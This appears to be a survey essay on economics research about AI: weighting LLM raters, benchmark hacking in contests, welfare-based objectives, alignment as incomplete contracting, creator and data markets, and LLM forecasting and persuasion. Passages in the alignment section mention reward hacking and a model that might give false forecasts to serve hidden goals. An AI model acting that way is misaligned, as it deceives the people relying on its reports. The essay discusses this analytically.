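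The paper has no experiments. Its participants are advertisers and content suppliers, who expect to pay for influence. Using the mechanism for RLHF would mean charging raters who pull the model away from what others want, though raters normally expect to be paid. The later data also helps only with facts, so user behaviour cannot show whether the rater with the ideal of 0.6 was lying about it.

### When the raters are models

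Developers increasingly use language models as raters, and often settle disagreements by majority vote. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, look for better rules. For questions with K possible answers, they give a model that is right with probability x a voting weight of

w = ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x)).

With two options, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. One 90% model therefore outweighs five 60% models, but not six. If the models' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed, no other rule based on the same information does better on average.

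Even without an answer key to measure the models' accuracy, it is possible to count how often they agree. In the paper's example, two models are always right and two guess between two options. A quarter of the votes are ties, and breaking them at random makes a majority vote right 7/8 of the time. The two accurate models always agree with each other, while a guesser agrees with any other model only half the time. The paper's Inverse Surprising Popularity rule uses these agreement rates to break every tie correctly.

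Ai and colleagues also estimated the models' accuracies from agreement rates and then applied the optimal weights. The table compares this method with majority voting and with the best of the four individual models, which included GPT-4o and Phi-4.

| Task | Majority vote | Estimated weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two answers is preferred (UltraFeedback) | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
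| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Which mothers will drop out of a phone health programme (ARMMAN) | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains are small but consistent. On MMLU the best single model still scored highest, although nobody could have identified it without knowing the answers. The gain was larger on MMLU questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong answer, with accuracy rising from 17.2% to 24.8%.

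Two models can also agree because they learned the same mistake from similar training data. The paper extends its theorems to models whose errors aren't independent, and its methods still beat majority voting with eight models, some from the same family. The paper doesn't treat the models as strategic. If their owners were paid according to voting weight, an owner might copy a popular rival's answers to look more reliable.

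The method assumes there is a right answer, which is the bigger obstacle to using it for human preferences. The rater who wants a score of 0.2 isn't less accurate than the other two. Weighting people by how often they agree with others would treat an unusual taste as an error.

### People who game the test

Strategic classification, the theory of people who alter their own data to get a better decision, predates chatbots. If a college admits everyone who scores at least 60 on a test, and coaching adds up to 10 points, applicants who would have scored 50 will get coached. The college can raise the cutoff to 70, but then an applicant who scores 65 without coaching is rejected. The aim is to design rules that account for these reactions in advance.

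A related problem is the bandit with self-interested arms. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and learns from the results. If the arms are sellers, one of them may offer unusually good service early on so that the algorithm picks it more often later. The damage depends on how much manipulation the sellers are capable of.

Competition adds to the pressure because passing a fixed bar is no longer enough. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models contestants who can raise their scores in two ways. Creative effort, such as devising a new approach, works better for people with more expertise. Mechanistic effort, such as trying thousands of settings, works equally well for everyone, and AI makes it more productive. The organiser wants creative effort but sees only the score. The paper was originally titled *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests*,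 and its third author is the Haifeng Xu at Chicago.

Qiu and colleagues prove that competition leads weaker contestants, but not the strongest, to put in more mechanistic effort than they would on their own. Weighting prizes more heavily towards the top places increases creative effort. But once AI is good enough, everyone relies on mechanistic effort and it is no longer possible to tell from the scores who is able.

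The paper tests its theory on nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning contests, using a language model to count the creative and mechanistic techniques in them. In the regressions, stronger contestants showed about 50% more creative effort than weaker ones and about the same mechanistic effort. The contests took place before ChatGPT, so the data can't test the prediction that scores become useless. That prediction also depends on AI helping much more with mechanistic work than with creative work. The paper claims that AI needs human direction on the hardest tasks, but the studies it cites for this date from 2023, and the claim looks doubtful for the models of late 2026.

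### Accuracy, welfare and who chooses the weights

All these methods need a goal. In *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2025) argue that the usual goal, accurate prediction, is the wrong one when the predictions are about people.

Rosenfeld and Xu's argument starts from scarcity. In their example, a school can afford to help only some of its students pass an exit exam, so it trains a model to predict who would benefit and uses the predictions to decide who gets help. They add that accuracy is also scarce, because no model is equally accurate for everyone.

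The next premise is that training for accuracy already involves a judgement about whose interests matter. It values every correct prediction equally, however much the person gains from it. People also respond to the system: some students will turn down a place, and others will make themselves look more suitable. Rosenfeld and Xu conclude that designers should model these responses and state openly whose benefit counts for how much. The measure of social welfare they propose is

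W = E[w(x) × u(x, y; π)],

where u is the benefit to person x, with outcome y, under the decision rule π, and w is the weight given to that person.

A less accurate model can produce much more total benefit. In a group of 100 students, 90 might gain 1 point each from a correct prediction and the other 10 might gain 20 points each. If all students are weighted equally, a model that is right about 88 of the 90 and 4 of the 10 is 92% accurate and produces a total benefit of 168 points. A model that is right about 80 of the 90 and 9 of the 10 is 89% accurate but produces 260 points.

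But someone has to find out that those ten students gain 20 points each. Rosenfeld and Xu acknowledge that if the system asks people how much they would gain, everyone has a reason to name the highest possible number. The welfare approach therefore depends on the work on honest reporting and can't replace it.

Someone also has to choose the weights, and Rosenfeld and Xu give this job to a "social planner", a real or imaginary body that represents society's preferences. They accept that critics have long objected to welfare economics for its subjective judgements, its comparisons of one person's benefit with another's, and its need for a central planner. Their best reply is that equal weights are also a choice. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks accuracy is neutral, but it leaves open who should choose the weights and what happens if they choose badly. They see proposals to settle such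 questions through voting and social choice theory as complementary to their own.

Rosenfeld and Xu argue that rules added after a model is built often fail once people respond to them. For example, admitting college applicants from two groups at equal rates does little for a minority whose members don't apply. This is their reply to a more practical objection, that engineers could build the most accurate model they can and leave the allocation to policymakers.

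The paper discusses regulation as a way to influence companies whose interests differ from the public's. It lists options including subsidies, licensing, audits and compulsory disclosure, but doesn't argue for any particular law.

### When the model is the agent

So far, the parties with incentives have been people and firms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply economics to the AI system itself. They compare alignment to the principal–agent problem, in which one party, such as an employer, relies on another whose interests differ. The reward function a designer gives an AI system corresponds to the contract.

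Contracts are usually incomplete, because nobody can specify what to do in every situation. A courier's contract may pay per parcel without mentioning that couriers shouldn't drive across people's lawns. The courier knows this anyway from laws and customs. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that could fill the gaps in their instructions in a similar way.

It is less clear that mechanism design can help with a model whose goals are unknown. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer knows everyone's reward function apart from a few parameters, and that everyone values money. The token auction requires less information, but it still relies on bidders to submit their true models. With an AI system, the designer may not know what the system wants, or whether "wants" is the right word. The developer also uses reward in training to change the model, rather than offering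 it as a wage that the model can accept or turn down.

Some of the lessons don't depend on the contestant's motives. If two kinds of effort raise a score and one is easier, selecting for high scores will tend to produce more of the easier kind, whether the contestant is a person or a program. Qiu and colleagues describe performance manipulation as the human counterpart of reward hacking, in which AI systems exploit flaws in their objectives. Their advice to build tests that people can't pass mainly by mechanistic effort seems equally sensible for AI.

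Checking reports against later facts also partly applies to language models. A developer can train a model on how its forecasts turned out without knowing what other goals the model might have. But a good record in training doesn't show whether the model would give a false forecast if that served its goals better. The theorems about honest reporting don't rule this out, because they apply only to participants whose payoffs have the form the designer assumed.

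## Content creators, data sellers and AI agents in markets

Language models depend on the writers, photographers and video makers whose work they learn from, as well as on the people who rate their answers. These creators also respond to incentives, and they can choose to stop producing work.

AI2050, the Schmidt Sciences programme that funds much of this research, interviewed Xu for its *Community Perspective* in 2025. He worried that people who earn a living from content may be driven out by tools that work far faster, and that a few giant companies might then produce most of what is on the internet. He also worried that if people stop creating, the models will lose the human-made data they need to improve.

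He was more hopeful about data sales. He expected authentic, high-quality data to become more valuable, so creators could earn money by supplying it directly to AI companies, even if no audience sees the work. Individual creators have little bargaining power, so he suggested that they band together. He also expected brokers to hire creators, negotiate with the AI companies and share out the revenue. Xu and his co-authors have modelled most of these possibilities, and their results are more mixed than his comments in the interview.

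### A contest for attention

In a Tullock contest, a standard model in economics, each player's share of a prize equals their share of the total effort. Suppose an audience's attention is worth $100, and a unit of content costs an AI company $1 and a human $4. In equilibrium, the AI company makes 16 units and the human makes 4, so the human keeps 20% of the attention. With two players, each player's share is the rival's unit cost divided by the sum of both unit costs.

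The human keeps 20% of the attention but makes only $4 in profit, spending $16 to earn $20, while the AI company spends $16 to earn $80. If a second AI company enters with the same low costs, the human stops producing. With the two companies making 25 units each, the human's first unit would cost $4 and bring in only about $2.

*Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) changes this model in two ways. First, the AI learns from its human rivals' content, so if they make s units in total, the AI makes α × s<sup>b</sup>. Here α measures how efficiently the AI uses data, and b, which is between 0 and 1, measures how fast its output grows with more data. Second, a human's first unit costs almost nothing to make, and each later unit costs more than the one before.

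These assumptions keep every human in the market, because the first unit of content costs almost nothing to make and always attracts enough attention to be worth making. Yao and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium if the AI's output grows with human content at least as fast as the audience does. In a large market, the AI can reduce total human output by at most a factor that doesn't grow with the market. They describe this as symbiosis, but with the default settings of their simulations, the bound allows human output to fall by up to 63% if α is 1 and 89% if α is 10.

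In a second version, creators can use the AI themselves at no cost. Sometimes their choices never settle into an equilibrium. For example, one creator switches to AI, and the other responds by making less. The AI then has less to learn from, so the first creator goes back to working by hand, which gives the second a reason to switch to AI. With a single topic, an equilibrium exists under a further condition, and the creators with the highest costs are the ones who use AI. If the number of creators grows much faster than the audience, almost all creators use AI.

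In the simulations, humans as a group produce and earn less as the AI improves, but the few efficient creators who still work by hand each produce and earn more. In one simulation with five topics, humans first concentrated on the popular topics, then moved to niche ones once the AI was strong enough. Xu might welcome this shift, since he complained to AI2050 that platforms neglect people who like classical music or history.

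Xu also told AI2050 that his group's first paper on the subject, apparently this one, found that AI would supplement human creation but "never override it". The paper's results are less reassuring, since in some conditions "only the very few top creators" still make their own content. The finding that human creators survive also depends on the AI's output falling as soon as theirs does, but a trained model retains what it learned from old articles after their authors stop writing. The paper also assumes that AI-made content is useless for training, but developers have since trained models heavily on text generated by other models.

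### News ages faster than history

*How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (Esmaeili, Lim and colleagues, 2024) models repeated competition between a human and an AI. In each round, both publish one piece, and a user chooses between them. The AI's quality on a topic depends on how much humans have already published about it, and older pieces can count for less. If pieces keep their value, the AI eventually catches up. But if a piece loses half its value every round, even a human who publishes constantly never gives the AI more than the equivalent of one fresh piece.

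Human creators can therefore stay in news or fashion indefinitely, but they eventually abandon history and basic mathematics. The second result holds only if a piece costs more to make than half of what a user's attention is worth, because users choose each side half the time once the AI matches human quality on a topic. The paper's simulation of lasting topics uses costs of 0.52 to 0.56, just above that threshold. On a single topic, a human with a cost of 0.4 would never have to leave.

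A human creator can earn more by publishing less on topics where information goes out of date. The paper's algorithm alternates between periods of publishing and equally long pauses, during which the AI's knowledge goes stale. Over a long period, the creator earns nearly half of the best possible total or more. In one constructed case, a human who publishes in more than a tenth of the rounds loses money overall. But the model treats all human creators as a single team, and an individual journalist who stopped writing to deprive the AI of data would mostly lose readers to other journalists.

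Esmaeili and colleagues also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm finds the best strategy for these topics, assuming the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard a certain logic problem is. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). This also refuted the randomised version, which makes a stronger claim. The hardness theorem is still valid as a conditional statement, but because its assumption is false, it no longer rules out a fast algorithm for these topics, though the refutation doesn't provide one.

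### Paying the people who train the AI

Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu (2025) look at the market from the platform's side in *GenAI vs. Human Creators*. The platform needs a certain amount of content on each topic. It buys some from human creators, whose costs it doesn't know, and uses AI to make more at almost no expense. Work on one topic can also improve the AI on another. For example, images help train a video generator.

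Their payment rule resembles a second-price payment. Suppose a creator's cost could be anywhere from $10 to $50 an article. The platform will buy 20 articles if the creator reports a cost of $30 or less, and otherwise only 10. For each article, it pays the highest reported cost at which it would still have bought that article. A creator who truthfully reports a cost of $20 receives $50 each for ten articles and $30 each for the other ten, or $800 in total, and makes a profit of $400. If the same creator claimed a cost of $40, they would sell only ten articles for $500 and make a profit of $300.

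No topic loses all its human creators in this model, because the first few pieces on any topic are cheap to make and improve the AI a lot. Human production can still be very low, and in one simulation it stays close to zero on one of two topics. On other topics the platform buys more human work than its users want to see, because the work is cheap or helps the AI elsewhere.

In the paper's simulations, adding AI to the market cut the platform's payments to creators from 30.90 to 16.52 on average, and the creators' production costs from 5.66 to 4.47. Ai and colleagues count the lower payments as a gain for the platform and the lower costs as a gain in social welfare, a measure that ignores who ends up with the money. But the creators' profit, which is payments minus costs, fell by more than half, from 25.24 to 12.05.

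Xu's suggestion that creators bargain as a group is fairly well supported. If the platform aims to maximise welfare, creators in a union do the same work for at least as much money as they would get separately. If the platform maximises its own revenue, a union can reduce that revenue but not increase it, though nobody knows the platform's best payment rule in this case.

The brokers Xu expected do worse in the model, where a broker promises the platform a fixed quantity before learning the creators' costs. If it has promised 20 articles, the creator can hold out for $50 each, raising the total price from $800 to $1,000. The broker must buy all 20 even if the creator turns out to be expensive, and it makes no profit itself. Ai and colleagues call this "lose-lose" because both the platform's revenue and social welfare fall, and they recommend regulation. The creator in the example gains, however,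 making $600 instead of $400. The brokers Xu described to AI2050 would share their revenue with creators, which makes them more like the paper's union.

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a platform that gives two creators a share of its AI revenue if they supply training data. At some prices, the AI earns money only if both contribute, and the shared revenue then leaves both better off. Payment can therefore persuade creators to supply data that helps the AI displace them.

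### Selling information the buyer hasn't seen

Buyers can't judge a dataset without looking at it, and once they have looked, they may not need to buy it.

Suppose a lender earns $100 if a borrower repays and loses $300 if the borrower defaults, and 80% of such borrowers repay. Lending to everyone makes $20 per borrower on average. Lending only to those who will repay would make $80, so a perfect credit report is worth up to $60. The lender can calculate this value without seeing the report. But if the seller charges more for good reports than for bad ones, the lender can infer the result from the quoted price and leave without buying.

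Chen, Xu and Zheng (2019), in *Selling Information Through Consulting*, solve this by having the seller act as a consultant. The buyer describes their situation, pays a fee that depends on the description, and receives a recommendation, such as "lend", instead of the data. A second lender who would lose only $200 on a default makes $40 without the report, so the report is worth only $40 to them. The first lender might pretend to be the second to get the lower price, but the seller can discourage this by making the cheaper advice less accurate. No other way of selling earns the seller more if the seller's and buyer's private information are independent and the seller knows the buyer's budget.

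If the buyer's and seller's information is correlated, the best fee may depend on the seller's recommendation and so reveal it. The buyer therefore deposits their whole budget first, then gets back either nothing or the deposit plus the seller's whole budget. Earlier researchers ignored budgets, so their mechanisms could require payments that budget limits would rule out. In one of their examples, a decision worth at most 5 required a deposit of 25,004 and a refund of either 0 or 50,000, and the seller earned no more than 2.

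Chen and colleagues assume that the seller is trustworthy and that the buyer knows how often the information would change their decision. These assumptions seem reasonable for credit reports, which lenders buy regularly. But the buyer of a new kind of training data often doesn't know what it contains or how much it will help.

The value of data also depends on what the buyer already has. *An Instrumental Value for Data Production and its Application to Data Pricing* (Ai, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of this value. In Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical model, the measure equals the information gain, or the reduction in the buyer's uncertainty. Suppose a buyer wants to estimate one number, and a single measurement is as uncertain as the buyer's initial guess. Ten measurements then provide a gain of ½ ln 11, or about 1.20, to a buyer who has none, but only ½ ln(111/101),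 or about 0.05, to a buyer who already has 100. A single price therefore can't suit both buyers. A seller limited to an existing pool of data generally can't collect its full value to the buyer. The paper's mechanism gets within log κ of that value, where κ measures how unevenly the pool covers the things a buyer might want to predict.

*Data Auctions for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Han, Esmaeili and colleagues, 2025) studies several buyers whose systems look up documents before answering a question. The buyers value documents that cover the questions they expect, and each document goes to only one buyer. Finding the best allocation is NP-hard even with two buyers, but a fast algorithm guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest possible benefit. That algorithm gives buyers a reason to lie. Adding a final step called data burning, which presumably leaves some documents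 unsold, makes honesty optimal and keeps the 63% guarantee. Selling each document to only one buyer helps sellers control their data and earn more, but it denies the document to the other buyers even though copying it is free.

### Forecasting and persuasion by language models

Language models can also take part in markets. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prophet Arena, which measures how well models forecast real events. Each day it adds 20 events from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if something happens. A search program gathers recent news, and every model receives the same news along with the current market prices. The models then give a probability for each possible outcome. The paper covers 1,367 events settled by 11 October 2025, comprising 72,136 yes-or-no questions. The models made their forecasts before anyone knew the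 answers, so they couldn't have memorised them.

One of Prophet Arena's measures is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where lower is better. A model that puts the probability of an event at 80% has an expected score of 0.16 if it reports 80%, and 0.20 if it reports 100%. The measure is therefore incentive compatible for a forecaster who cares only about the score. Prophet Arena also calculates how much money the forecasts would have made at market prices.

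Many models gave probabilities that roughly matched how often events happened, and Yang and colleagues call their market returns promising. But the models recalled past events incorrectly, misinterpreted sources, and incorporated new information more slowly than the market as the outcome approached. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may have improved.

The models were shown the market prices, so they could get a good Brier score largely by copying them. Beating the market is better evidence of forecasting skill, but it isn't evidence of strategic skill. Prophet Arena calculates the returns afterwards, so no other trader reacts to a model's bets or tries to mislead it.

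In *AI Realtor*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a system that writes persuasive property descriptions. It learned from Zillow listings which selling points, such as "bright room", fit which homes. It also asks buyers what they care about and looks for features that are rare in the area. In a test with potential home buyers, its descriptions beat those of human experts 70% of the time, with similar factual accuracy.

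The comparison wasn't quite even, because the human experts had written for the general public while the AI knew what each reader wanted. The result may therefore reflect personalisation as much as writing quality. Choosing the better of two descriptions is also very different from deciding to buy a house.

Personalisation may also make descriptions less accurate. The system normally mentions a selling point only if its score for that home is at least 0.5, but it adds a bonus for features the buyer likes. It can therefore describe a room that scores 0.4 for brightness as a "bright room" to a buyer who wants one. Wu and colleagues checked accuracy against the listing data, which would catch a wrong number of bedrooms more easily than an exaggerated adjective.

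Wu and colleagues use information design, the theory of choosing what to reveal, only as a guide. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to cover wording. In its model, a seller first chooses a framing, such as a slogan, which shapes what customers believe before they learn anything about a particular product. The seller then sends signals about each product, as in ordinary Bayesian persuasion.

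Suppose 30% of a brand's jackets are good, and customers buy a jacket only if they think it is at least 50% likely to be good. Everybody buys if the brand's slogan raises that estimate to 50%, but nobody buys at 49%, so a tiny error in predicting the slogan's effect can leave the brand with no sales. If the brand also recommends individual jackets, customers who start at 49% will still follow its advice when it recommends every good jacket and 96% of the bad ones. It then sells 97% of its jackets, almost as many as at 50%.

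Dütting and colleagues prove in general that when the signals are fixed and the seller chooses only the framing, small errors can cause large losses, and finding even a nearly optimal belief to induce is NP-hard. When the seller can choose both the framing and the signals, the best achievable payoff changes smoothly with customers' beliefs, and an algorithm gets close to the optimum in slightly more than polynomial time.

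This helps sellers but is worrying for customers. In the standard model, a rational receiver who starts with the right odds ends up with beliefs that are correct on average, however much the sender bluffs. A slogan can remove that protection by changing the starting odds. When customers start with a 50% belief that a jacket is good, they buy every jacket, although 70% are bad.

The theory assumes that the seller can predict how a slogan will change beliefs. In the paper's case study, language models make these predictions and also write the slogans. The results show that the method can find wording that works if customers respond as the models predict. The paper does only preliminary work on whether real customers would respond this way.
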